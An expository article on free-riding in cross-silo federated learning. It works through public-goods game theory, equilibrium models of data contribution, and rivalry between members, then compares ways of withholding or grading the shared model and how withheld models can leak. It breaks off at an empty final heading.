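# Free-riders in federated learning: when withholding the shared model sustains data contribution

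## Federated learning as a public good

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains the model on its own computers, using its own records, and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed the method for mobile phones, because people's photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted it, often because privacy law or commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing records. A group of organisations that trains a model this way is a consortium, and each organisation is a member.

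In federated learning, every member usually gets the same finished model regardless of how much it contributed, so each has some reason to leave the work to the others.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the model's predictions fit the data. The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, does this in rounds. A central server sends the current parameters to the members. Each member trains the model on its own records, usually for several passes, and ends up with a slightly different list of numbers. It returns this list, its update, to the server. The server then takes a weighted average of all the lists:

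$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the list that member $k$ returned, $n_k$ is the number of records the member trained on, and $n$ is the total number of records across all members. The server sends the new average $w_{t+1}$ to everyone, and the next round begins.

Suppose three hospitals train a shared model on 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans respectively. Their updates get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the average. The third hospital supplies a tenth of the data but downloads the full model.

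Averaging the parameters of separately trained models doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average fitted the full training set clearly better than either model alone. Members of a federation therefore gain from combining their models only if they all start each round from the same shared model. This matters for withholding, because a member who is denied the current shared model can't start the next round from it.

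### Why organisations and not phones

Researchers call training across phones cross-device federated learning, and training across organisations cross-silo. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, put the typical cross-silo consortium at 2 to 100 participants and the largest cross-device networks at up to ten billion. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, give figures of up to a hundred organisations and millions of devices.

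The free-rider problem depends more on who wants the model. In a phone network, a company starts the training and can pay phone owners to take part. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) point out in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that the members of a consortium start the training themselves and pay the server to do the averaging. They do this to get the model, so refusing it to a member takes away what it joined for, whereas a phone owner might hardly notice.

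Organisations also take part repeatedly, whereas a given phone will probably join a training task only once and has no fixed identifier by which the server could recognise it. A hospital is identifiable, takes part in round after round, and returns to train the next model because it keeps admitting new patients and the old model becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues give the example of MELLODDY, a long-running drug research project with 17 partners. A consortium with partners like these can keep track of what each one did and respond to it.

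Finally, members may be competitors. Avent and colleagues note that an organisation may fear helping rivals that contribute less but receive the same model. For these reasons, the focus here is on consortia of organisations, and phone networks are discussed only for contrast.

### The token game

Economists study this kind of situation with a simple game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in the laboratory, four players each receive 20 tokens. Each decides, at the same time as the others, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. If player $i$ gives $g_i$ tokens, its payoff is

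$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20, so everyone prefers that all give. But if one player keeps its tokens while the other three give theirs, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three givers end up with 24 each, while the defector has 24 plus its original 20, or 44.

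The table sets out one player's earnings for each number of others who give all their tokens.

| Others who give all 20 tokens | Earnings from giving 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the 20 tokens than by giving them away. Each token given away returns only 0.4 to the giver, a loss of 0.6, and 20 such losses make 12. But the same token returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the group as a whole, so everyone would be richer if everyone gave than if no one did.

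A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Universal giving is not an equilibrium, since any one player could switch to keeping and earn 44 tokens instead of 32. Universal keeping is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to giving would fall from 20 tokens to 8, and it is the only one in this game. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and this one leaves each of the four players 12 tokens worse off than under universal giving.

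The result depends on the return per token. It must be below 1, or members would get back at least what they gave, and above 0.25, or giving would not benefit the group of four as a whole.

Unlike the tokens in the game, a hospital's scans are not used up when it trains on them. By holding back, the hospital saves computing and staff time, avoids some exposure of its patients' privacy, and perhaps keeps a lead over competitors. The 0.4 corresponds to what a member gains when its own contribution improves the shared model. This figure will differ between members and will usually shrink as the model gets better, because the hundred-thousandth scan improves a model less than the hundredth. *Alliance Makes Difference?* (Chen, Hu and Jiang, 2022) includes such complications and still proves that zero participation can be a Nash equilibrium when all members receive the same model.

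Group size also seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this point to David Hume, who observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, while a thousand neighbours will each try to leave the work to others. Consortia fall between these sizes. A hospital that knows it is indispensable in a group of two can reasonably suspect that it isn't in a group of eighty.

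### What kind of good is a trained model?

Economists sort goods by two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. For example, once someone eats a grain of rice, nobody else can eat it. A good is excludable if its provider can stop particular people from using it. A public good has neither property. National defence is the standard example, since it protects all residents at once and its provider cannot exclude individual households. A good that is non-rivalrous but excludable, such as a film in a cinema, is a club good.

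A trained model is non-rivalrous in the technical sense, because it is a file that is easy to copy and one bank's use of a fraud detector does not degrade another bank's copy. But when participants compete, the benefit each gets from the model can depend on who else has it. *Adaptive incentive for cross-silo federated learning* (2023) starts from the concern that rivals also profit from the shared model and may take market share. A bank that catches more fraud than its neighbours has an advantage, and it loses that advantage when they all run the same detector.

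The designers of a federated learning system choose who receives the shared model, so the usual description of it as non-excludable is wrong, or at least misleading. Chen and colleagues describe it that way because every organisation can obtain the model regardless of its contribution, which is accurate for ordinary federated averaging. But the server could send a member nothing, or a worse model, and Avent and colleagues already listed final models of differing performance among the possible incentives. In this respect a trained model is closer to the film than to national defence, because it is a club good that most designers have decided to give away free.

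Goods can move between these categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology has since made it possible to exclude listeners. Excluding members from a federated model requires both new rules and engineering, because a member needs the current shared model in order to train. By round 50 it already holds the average from round 49, so refusing it the final version would deprive it of only the last small improvement. Effective withholding therefore has to begin during training, and there are several methods for doing this.

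Working consortia mostly exclude organisations at entry, before any model is shared. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. The networks they heard about typically require roughly equal contributions, fix the terms by contract under one trusted coordinator, and share the final model with all members. As a result, partnerships tend to form among organisations of similar size, which leaves out many that have little data and would benefit most.

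The free-rider problem can still arise when a good is excludable, because it requires only that people can expect to receive the good without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tax-funded health care. A state could turn away people who evade their taxes, but as long as it treats everyone, people gain by evading. Calling a federated model a public good fairly describes how consortia run today, but it makes the arrangement sound more permanent than it is.

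### Four kinds of participant

Much writing on the subject uses "free-rider" loosely for any member whose contribution disappoints. A poor contribution can have at least four causes, and they call for different responses.

A free-rider in the strict sense contributes nothing of value and still takes the model. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe how a free-rider can disguise this. It can return the parameters it has just received, unchanged or with a little random noise added, or it can imitate an update by subtracting one round's model from the next. Suppose a bank joins a fraud-detection consortium, claims to have trained on a tenth of all the records, and sends back the model it was given. One tenth of the new average is then the old model, so the model moves only nine tenths as far in that round as the honest members alone would have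 moved it. Training still tends to converge, which makes the bank easy to overlook.

Other members have plenty of data but choose to contribute little. A large hospital with 50,000 scans might train on 5,000 of them, or skip half the rounds. In *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Ke and colleagues (2022) point to privacy concerns as a motive. A hospital with excellent records may also see little reason to improve the models of partners whose records are poor. Its contribution is real and useful but smaller than it could be, and a suitable reward or penalty might persuade it to contribute the rest.

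A small rural hospital may contribute all 400 of its scans and still look like a free-rider beside its partners. A hospital with unusual data may look like one too. One oncology specialist told Kuo and colleagues that CT scans differ between hospitals even in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. A hospital with its own scanning habits, or with patients from a distinctive region, will return updates that point away from the other members' updates, though its data may be what the shared model lacks. Threatening such a hospital achieves little, at least in the short run, because it has no more scans to contribute. If the consortium expels it, the other members lose its data and the hospital's patients lose the better model.

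The term "low contributor" covers both a large hospital that holds back data and a small one that doesn't, since both contribute much less than other members. They can be hard to tell apart because the server receives only a list of numbers and a count of records, never the records themselves.

The saboteur wants to damage the model or manipulate it for their own ends. Suppose a criminal group has broken into one bank's systems and relabels its own fraudulent payments as legitimate before each round of training. The bank's updates then train the shared detector to let those payments through at every member bank. Models of free-riding usually leave out saboteurs, who may contribute a great deal of data, and Chen and colleagues assume that members may be lazy or selfish but do not attack. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, since withholding the model deters only members who want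 a good one, unlike the criminals in this example.

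## Why members contribute too little when all receive the same model

Data points bring diminishing returns, unlike the tokens in the earlier game. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) took this into account when they modeled a consortium whose members each decide how much data to collect. They found that when everyone receives the same model, the whole consortium may collect no more data than one member would have alone.

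### Accuracy and cost

In their model, a member's utility is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of the data it contributes. If member $i$ contributes $m_i$ points at a cost of $c_i$ each, and all members together contribute $M$ points, then

$$u_i = a(M) - c_i m_i, \qquad a(M) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/M}.$$

Here $a_{opt}$ is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and $k$ measures how hard the task is. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so if the formula gives a negative number, the model is useless. The cost can represent labelling work, staff time or the privacy risk of using a record.

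Suppose that $a_{opt}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 1 and each data point costs $c = 0.0001$, so that 100 data points cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. A member working alone collects data as long as the next point adds more accuracy than it costs. With $m$ points, the next one adds about $\sqrt{k}/m^{3/2}$. This gain is 0.001 at 100 points, ten times the cost, but it falls to 0.0001 at 464 points, so the member stops there. In general, the member stops at $m^* = (k/c^2)^{1/3}$. With 464 points, its model has an accuracy of 0.857 and its data have cost 0.046, so its utility is 0.811.

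### Why the total does not grow

When several members have free access, each receives the model trained on all the data, however much it contributed. Suppose one member has a lower cost per point than any other. Each member still weighs the cost of the next point against the accuracy it would add, but that gain now depends on the total number of points contributed, regardless of who supplied them.

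If the members together contribute less data than the member with the lowest collection cost would collect alone, that member gains by adding more. Once the total reaches that amount, the accuracy gained from one more data point equals that member's cost of collecting it and is less than anyone else's cost. Any other member that had contributed data would save more by cutting back than it lost in accuracy. So in equilibrium, the lowest-cost member collects what it would have collected alone, and the rest collect nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding.

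A small difference in cost is enough to leave one member collecting all the data. If one of ten members had a cost of 0.00009 per point and the other nine had a cost of 0.0001, that member would collect about 498 points and the others would collect none.

With ten equal members, the theory determines the total contribution, 464 points, but not how the members divide it. One member may supply all of it, or each may supply about 46 points. In either case, no member gains by changing its own contribution.

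The group as a whole would be better off with far more data, because each point improves all ten members' models. Their joint utility is highest when one more point would raise each model's accuracy by a tenth of the point's cost. This happens at about 2,154 points in total, or 215 per member.

| Arrangement for ten equal members | Points behind each model | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
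| Each works alone | 464 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Free access, one member collects everything | 464 | 0.857 | 0.811 for that member, 0.857 for the other nine |
| Free access, equal split | 464 | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| Highest joint utility, equal split | 2,154 | 0.907 | 0.885 |

In the last row, each member collects less than half the data it would collect alone and still gets a better model. But this arrangement is not an equilibrium under free access, because a member that dropped its 215 data points would lower the accuracy from 0.907 to 0.905 and save 0.022 in costs.

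The word "catastrophic" describes the amount of data collected better than it describes the members' welfare. The members' utilities add up to 8.11 when they work alone and 8.53 under free access, and the highest possible total is 8.85. Free access therefore achieves slightly more than half of the possible gain. This gain comes from members no longer each collecting 464 data points, not from a more accurate model, so a hospital's patients would be no better off.

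### Tasks too costly for one member

A member working alone can get a utility of at most $a_{opt} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$. This is positive only if the cost per point is below $a_{opt}^3/(27k)$, or about 0.032 in the example. The smallest useful dataset has $4k/a_{opt}^2$ points, which is between four and five in the example. Karimireddy and colleagues give these limits as $a_{opt}^3/3k$ and $4a_{opt}^2/k$, which are almost certainly misprints. At their cost limit, their own formula gives a utility of about −1.03, and their dataset size would mean that harder tasks need less data.

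Above the cost limit, nobody starts the task alone. If one member has a strictly lower cost than the others, nobody starts it under free access either, because that member would have to do all the work, which isn't worth it to a single member. Ten members who split the cost could gain from the task at any cost up to about 0.318 per point, ten times the solo limit. When the cost is between the two limits, free access therefore prevents the consortium from doing a task that could benefit all its members but that none of them would do alone.

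Exactly equal costs are an exception. At a cost of 0.05, ten members who each supply a tenth of a small dataset each have a utility of 0.176. A member that stopped contributing would drop to 0.173, so sharing the work is an equilibrium, though everyone contributing nothing is another. With ten members, equilibria in which they share the work exist up to a cost of about 0.093, but any difference in cost between the contributors breaks them.

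### When the keenest members run out of data

The cheapest member in this theory can collect as much data as it wants. A hospital has only so many scans, and Zhang and colleagues include such a ceiling in their model of a single training run. Each member chooses how many of its records to train on, weighing the loss from an inaccurate model against its computing costs. Its best response to the others is

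$$x_n = \min\{D_n,\ \max\{h_n - X_{-n},\ 0\}\}, \qquad h_n = \sqrt[3]{\frac{\rho_n^2}{4\,G\,E_n^2}}.$$

In this formula, $x_n$ is the number of records member $n$ uses, $D_n$ is the number it has, and $X_{-n}$ is the number all the others use. $\rho_n$ is the value member $n$ places on accuracy, $E_n$ is its computing cost per record, and $G$ is the number of training rounds. One can read $h_n$ as the total amount of data at which the member no longer finds another record worth its cost. If the others fall short of that total, the member fills the gap as far as its records allow. If they have reached it, the member uses none of its records. The server's fee and the cost of communication do not affect the choice, because the member pays them whether it trains on many records or none.

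Suppose five hospitals have 1,000 records each, and their values of $h_n$ are 5,000, 3,500, 2,400, 1,500 and 800. The first two contribute all their records and would still like a larger total. The third adds 400 records, which brings the total from 2,000 to its $h_n$ of 2,400. The last two free-ride, contributing nothing because the total already exceeds their $h_n$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when members hold equal amounts of data and differ in the ratio of $\rho_n$ to $E_n$, the equilibrium always has members with high ratios contributing everything, those with low ratios contributing nothing, and at most one in between contributing part of its data. A partial contributor stops when the total contribution reaches its own $h_n$, and no two members have the same $h_n$, so there can be only one. If two members did have the same $h_n$, they could split the contribution between them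 in several ways.

The five hospitals get a model trained on 2,400 records, whereas each could have used at most 1,000 alone. Collaboration under free access can therefore produce a better model than working alone when no member has enough data to meet its own needs. But 2,600 of the 5,000 records remain unused. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of free-riders grows with the number of members and the size of their datasets. This makes sense because the keenest members then meet everyone else's needs sooner.

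They also prove that the member with the highest ratio always contributes something. This result depends on their formula for accuracy loss, which goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero. Karimireddy and colleagues instead assume that accuracy cannot fall below a minimum, so members can choose to contribute nothing to a task.

### What a point costs and what it adds

Both theories hold only if contributing data places some burden on the member. Many organisations already have their records, and if using one more added no burden, a member without rivals would have no reason to hold it back. In practice there is always some burden, but the free-riding problem is probably milder where the records are already cleaned and labelled.

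The prediction that only one member contributes also assumes a constant cost per data point. Suppose instead that the cost of each further point rises in proportion to the number a member has already collected. Ten equal members would then each collect some data, since the first few points cost each of them little. With the same accuracy curve and free access to the model, their total would be about 2.5 times what one member would collect alone, while the best total for the group would be about 6.3 times the solo amount. Karimireddy and colleagues write that their results extend to rising costs, which is true of the shortfall but not of the claim that only one member contributes.

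They also assume that everyone knows how accuracy grows with data. Their formula simplifies a theoretical guarantee on accuracy and is not a curve measured on a real task. The free-riding theorem holds for other curves with diminishing gains, though the size of the loss changes. In the ten-member example, error shrinks with the square root of the data, and the best total is 4.6 times the free-access total. If error shrank only with the tenth root, the best total would be about eight times the free-access total. A real consortium learns its curve by training, so a hospital that overestimates the gain from additional scans may contribute more than the theory predicts, and one that underestimates it may contribute less.

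### When a member's own data help it most

The results so far assume that it makes no difference whose data a model learns from. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this assumption on handwritten characters held by two participants. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share that came from the first participant. As that share rose, the model's error on the first participant's own characters fell.

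Members have a reason to contribute when other people's data can't fully replace their own. Suppose that in the ten-member example, a point from another member is worth only a tenth as much as one of a member's own. In equilibrium, every member then contributes about 244 points and nobody free-rides. The other nine members' 2,199 points are worth about 220 of a member's own, which brings the total to 464, the same as before. Each model is therefore only as accurate as the one a member would have trained alone. The best contribution for the group would be about 375 points each, so members give about a third too little, compared with nearly four fifths too little when data are interchangeable.

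In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) reach a more favourable result in a related setting, where each member wants to meet its own accuracy target with as little data as possible. Suppose that the benefits of data add up, and that one of a member's own points helps it more than one point from each of the other members combined. They prove that everyone then contributes in equilibrium, and that the total is the smallest that meets all the targets. But a member with a fixed target places no value on accuracy beyond it, which is what the ten members in the earlier example lose.

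When members' data overlap more, some of them may contribute nothing even in the best equilibrium. Blum and colleagues construct a case in which one central member's data are useful to everyone, while each other member's data are useful only to that member and the central one. In the solution with the smallest total contribution, the central member supplies most of the data. But any other member's contribution is enough to meet the central member's target, so the central member has no reason to contribute more, and the rest must largely provide for themselves. The total contribution then exceeds the smallest possible by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of members, around ten for 100 members.

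Procaccia and colleagues give a smaller example with two participants, Alice and Bob. Each mostly sees one kind of case and rarely sees the other's, but both need a model that handles both kinds. If each labels one example, they will probably cover both. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice must keep sampling until she finds one of Bob's cases, which takes about 100 samples on average if one in 100 of her cases is of that kind. This is also an equilibrium, since neither can label fewer examples and still get a good enough model by acting alone. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that in other settings even the best equilibrium can require arbitrarily more examples than cooperation.

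An experiment by Blum and colleagues suggests that members can often free-ride even when their datasets differ moderately. They used federated averaging to train a model to recognise handwritten characters for four members, two with easier images and two with harder ones. Each member wanted 70% accuracy on its own images. When one randomly chosen member used only a quarter of its data, it still reached the target 94% of the time. None of the four could reach it by training alone on half of their data or less. A different algorithm, which draws less data from members that have already met their targets, cut the free-rider's success rate to 45%. However, all four members were recognising the same kinds of characters, so hospitals with very different patients might find it harder to rely on one another.

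### Rivals in the same market

Competitors lose something when another member's model improves, a loss not considered so far. This gives them a second reason to hold data back, even when contributing is free.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, separate this motive from the first by leaving out the cost of contributing. They consider two firms, such as taxi companies, that can use a better model to lower running costs. If the firms share all their data, each becomes more efficient, but so does its rival. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm gains from full sharing only if its rival holds a large enough part of their combined data. This threshold rises as the firms' products become more alike.

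Suppose that firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and that the avoidable part of their costs halves when their data double. If product similarity runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), their formula implies that at a similarity of 0.2, a firm gains from sharing if its rival holds more than about 24% of the data. At 0.8, the rival must hold more than about 39%. A firm with three quarters of the data would therefore agree to share at a similarity of 0.2 but refuse at 0.8.

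Tsoy and Konstantinov find that when two firms can negotiate over partial sharing, the smaller one shares everything and the larger one holds some data back if the gap between them is wide. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, seem to find the opposite. In their model, two competitors that have agreed to train together both contribute all their data. The data-rich firm instead protects itself by refusing to join when competition is strong and the gap in data is large.

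The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether a firm can still use the data it withholds. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that a firm can use all its own data whether or not it shares them, so sharing another record helps only the rival. Meng and colleagues assume that a firm that joins relies on the shared model alone, so withholding data also worsens its own product. A bank that can adjust the shared model on its private records is closer to the first case, and a bank that must use the shared model unchanged is closer to the second.

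Competitors can still find data-sharing terms that suit them all. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that exchange data directly and compete for customers on the precision of their models. In the simplest version, a firm's market share is its precision divided by the sum of all firms' precisions, and its profit is that share times its precision. For example, two firms might start with precisions of 0.8 and 0.4, while a model trained on all their data would have a precision of 0.9.

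| Arrangement | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| Full sharing | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| Partial sharing, precisions 0.9 and 0.45 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.750 |

Full sharing gives the highest joint profit, but the larger firm would refuse because it would be worse off. Under partial sharing, the larger firm receives all the data, and the smaller one receives just enough to raise its precision by the same proportion as the larger firm's. Their market shares stay the same and both profits rise by 12.5%. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that an arrangement that benefits every firm always exists in their model. In this example, the arrangement depends on giving the smaller firm less than the full data, which is similar to giving it a graded model reward.

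*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied rivalry between members and differences in their data separately, although the two are connected. Colin-Mourre and colleagues observe that firms usually find each other's data useful because they serve overlapping customers, which also makes them competitors. A bank in a distant region poses little threat, but its records may also improve the model less.

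## Ways to withhold a model from some participants

Ordinary federated averaging makes it hard to give one firm a less accurate model than another, as in the last example, because every member already has a nearly finished model by the time the consortium decides whom to exclude.

Withholding therefore needs a different training protocol. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in what they leave in the low contributor's hands.

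### Sending part of each update

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, let each member keep its own copy of the model and control how much of each round's progress reaches that copy. All copies start out identical. A round then works as follows:

1. Each member trains on its own data and uploads its update.
2. The server scales the updates to equal length and adds them up, giving more weight to members with higher contribution scores.
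3. It compares the direction of each member's update with that of the combined update. The closer the match, the more the member's score rises.
4. It sends each member the combined update with the smallest entries set to zero. Members with lower scores get more zeros.
5. Each member adds what it received to its own copy.

If the model has $D$ parameters and member $i$ has the score $r_i$, the member receives the largest $q_i$ entries of the update, where

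$$q_i = \left\lfloor D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_k \tanh(\beta r_k)} \right\rfloor.$$

The tanh function rises steeply and then levels off, so a larger $\beta$ brings low scorers' share of the update closer to the top scorer's. The member with the highest score always gets the whole update, and if $\beta$ is very large, everyone else does too.

In one experiment, five members each held 600 images of handwritten digits, and three of the members had random errors in 20%, 40% and 60% of their labels. On average, the server removed 34.9%, 67.6% and 83.0% of the entries from the updates it sent these three, and at most 3.5% from the updates it sent the other two. The more label errors a member had, the further its copy of the model ended up from the server's.

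Removing 83% of the entries is a milder penalty than it sounds, because the server removes the smallest ones first. In another of their tests, ten members held very unequal numbers of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. The members' models averaged 60% accuracy and the best reached 62%, so having less data lowered a member's accuracy only slightly. Members training alone averaged 43%, so small contributors still gained a lot from the others. The gap between the average and the best was wider when some members had images of only a few digits and others had all ten. The average was then 74% and the best 95%. But ordinary federated averaging, which withholds nothing, gave 53% and 93% on the same data, so withholding probably didn't cause the gap.

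This method can also damage the shared model, because members' copies drift apart and updates combine well only when they start from the same parameters. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the images split evenly. The shared model reached 61% accuracy, compared with 90% under ordinary averaging, and members' own copies were on average 15 points worse than models they had trained alone. Xu and colleagues had found their method ahead on an even split, by 61% to 48%, but ordinary averaging did so poorly in their test that the comparison is weak evidence for the method.

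In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed remedying this by having the server occasionally send everyone the full model, which brings the copies back together. Tastan and colleagues object that this helps free-riders. If the server did this in a random tenth of the rounds, a free-rider would have a 65% chance of receiving the full model at least once in the last ten rounds.

*How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with no shared model. Each member trains its own model and downloads selected parts of other members' updates, within a budget that depends on what it has shared. A free-rider that earns no budget has only its own model, which may be useless if it has no data.

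### Using less data or adding noise

The server can also prepare a worse copy by training it on less data. In the accuracy formula that Karimireddy and colleagues use, ten members who contribute 2,154 data points in total can train a model to an accuracy of 0.907. To give a low contributor an accuracy of only 0.88, the server trains that member's copy on 816 of the points, chosen at random.

This is simple when members send their data to the server and receive only a finished model, as their theory assumes. In federated learning, the server has no pool of records to sample from, so it would have to train each grade of model separately, using updates from only some members or asking members to train on only some of their records. Tastan and colleagues point out that a random selection of updates may include those of the best contributors, so the low contributor's model might be quite good.

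The idea of rewarding members with models of different quality goes back to Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*. They considered training on subsets of the data but rejected it because real records differ in value. Finding a subset with exactly the right value could mean searching every subset, and even 40 records have more than a trillion.

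One way to give some members a weaker model is to add noise to the training data. A trusted central party collects everyone's data and decides how good each member's model should be. It then trains a separate model for each member, using that member's own records unchanged and everyone else's records with random noise added to the outcomes, such as how far a patient's diabetes has progressed. A member gets the full model if there is no noise, and only what its own data could have given it if the noise is unlimited. The central party searches between these extremes for the amount of noise that gives the intended quality.

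Leaving the member's own records clean prevents the member from getting around the penalty by training the copy on them again, because the copy has already learned all it can from them. If the server instead added noise to the parameters of a finished model, the member could probably repair some of the damage by training on its own data.

The noise controls accuracy only loosely. Sim and colleagues set the quality of a copy by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which doesn't always match how well the copy predicts. In their tests on diabetes patients and California house prices, about 15% of the copies predicted worse than a model trained on the member's own data, and some low contributors got better predictions than the top contributor. In a test with ten members, milder grading left most of them with nearly the best possible predictions, perhaps because the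 task didn't need all the data. A bigger drawback for hospitals is that the central party must see the raw records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Giving out a smaller network

The method of Tastan and colleagues gives low contributors a smaller part of the shared model. It uses a slimmable network, which still works when some of the units in each layer are missing. At every training step, members update both the full network and a version of random width, where width is the share of units kept in each layer. After training, the server measures the accuracy of each width and assigns one to each member. A low contributor receives a working model that is less accurate than the full one, and it never gets the remaining parameters.

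The server chooses the widths so that all members gain roughly the same amount of accuracy over training alone. Suppose two hospitals could reach 60% and 70% on their own, and the full network reaches 90%. The second hospital gets the full network and the first gets a version that reaches 80%, so both gain 20 points. Ideally, the gap in accuracy between any two members' models is the same as the gap between the models they could train alone.

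The full network loses little or no accuracy from this kind of training. It was the most accurate model in 17 of 24 comparisons with ordinary averaging and two earlier withholding methods, and ordinary averaging was the most accurate in the other seven. In a test with 3,597 users, each round took about 31% longer than with ordinary averaging.

The gap between high and low contributors was large when their data were very unequal. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, two members held 40% of the data each and the rest shared the other 20%. Members' average accuracy was 10.7 points lower than when everyone received the full model and trained it a little further. When networks could be as narrow as a tenth of the full width, the average was 20.6 points lower. The two large members still received the full network, so the small ones must have lost more than these averages.

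Slimming the network after training doesn't keep the full version from low contributors, because every member has already held it during training. Tastan and colleagues offer two solutions. Members can train inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents the processor's owner can't read. Or the server can send low contributors narrow networks from the start and adjust the widths as its estimates of each member's contribution improve. The second option needs no special hardware, but low contributors can then help train only part of the model.

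### Keeping the model on a server

A consortium can also keep the finished model on a server and let members query it. For example, a hospital uploads a scan, and the server returns a diagnosis. Members who contribute little can get fewer answers, less accurate ones, or none. Because they don't hold the model's parameters, the consortium can cut them off at any time, even years after training.

Hosting protects the model only if members couldn't copy it during training, so it must be combined with sealed hardware or another way of restricting what they receive. It also requires hospitals to send out patients' scans every time they use the model, which the privacy rules that led them to federated learning may forbid. Running the finished model in sealed hardware at each hospital could keep the scans on site, and the hardware could stop running the model when a member's access expired.

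### How withheld models leak

An excluded member loses the difference in value between the shared model and the best model it can get otherwise. That alternative is usually a model trained on the member's own data, but a leak can provide a better one.

Suppose a hospital could reach 70% accuracy alone and 90% with the shared model, and would give up as many as 8 points to avoid contributing properly. The threat of exclusion then works only if exclusion would lower its accuracy by more than 8 points. The table shows how this loss shrinks when the hospital can get a good model another way with negligible effort or expense.

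| Best alternative after exclusion | Accuracy | Loss from exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on its own scans | 70% | 20 points |
| Imitation of the hosted model | 85% | 5 points |
| Public model | 88% | 2 points |
| Copy from another member | 90% | None |

The hospital has enough reason to contribute only in the first row. The threat can still work when a leak is possible but not certain. If the hospital has a 50% chance of getting a copy from another member and must otherwise rely on its own model, its expected loss is 10 points, which is still enough to make contributing worthwhile. At a 60% chance, the expected loss falls to 8 points, which is not enough.

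Competitors have little reason to pass copies of the model to excluded participants, but hospitals with the same owner or a shared research programme might. Contracts can forbid sharing, and if each member's copy is slightly different, the consortium may be able to trace a leaked one. If the consortium hosts the model instead of distributing it, members can't pass on the file, but a member with full access could still submit an excluded partner's scans as its own.

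Low contributors may also pool what they have received, and some methods resist this better than others. The partial updates of Xu and colleagues are nested, so in any round a member who receives fewer entries gets only entries that a member who receives more also gets. Two low contributors who pool their downloads therefore gain nothing beyond what the one with more entries already had. The same is true of slimmed networks, since each narrow version is part of every wider one. Noisy copies are more vulnerable, because averaging the predictions of two copies with independent noise cancels some of that noise.

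A free-rider can imitate a hosted model by collecting its answers and training its own model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. Distillation is standard in machine learning. In the system that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, members train their own models partly on the shared model's predictions. The server also sends everyone the shared model in each round, so a free-rider there would not need to imitate it. A hospital that uses a hosted detector in its daily work would collect thousands of labelled scans without doing anything suspicious. Limiting the number of questions would slow this down, but it would also make the detector less useful to honest members.

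The consortium has the least control over public models, which a hospital can download and adapt to its own patients without breaking any rule. Sim and colleagues note that their rewards work best when no member can train a good model alone, and a strong public model makes that condition harder to meet.

### What a refusal costs

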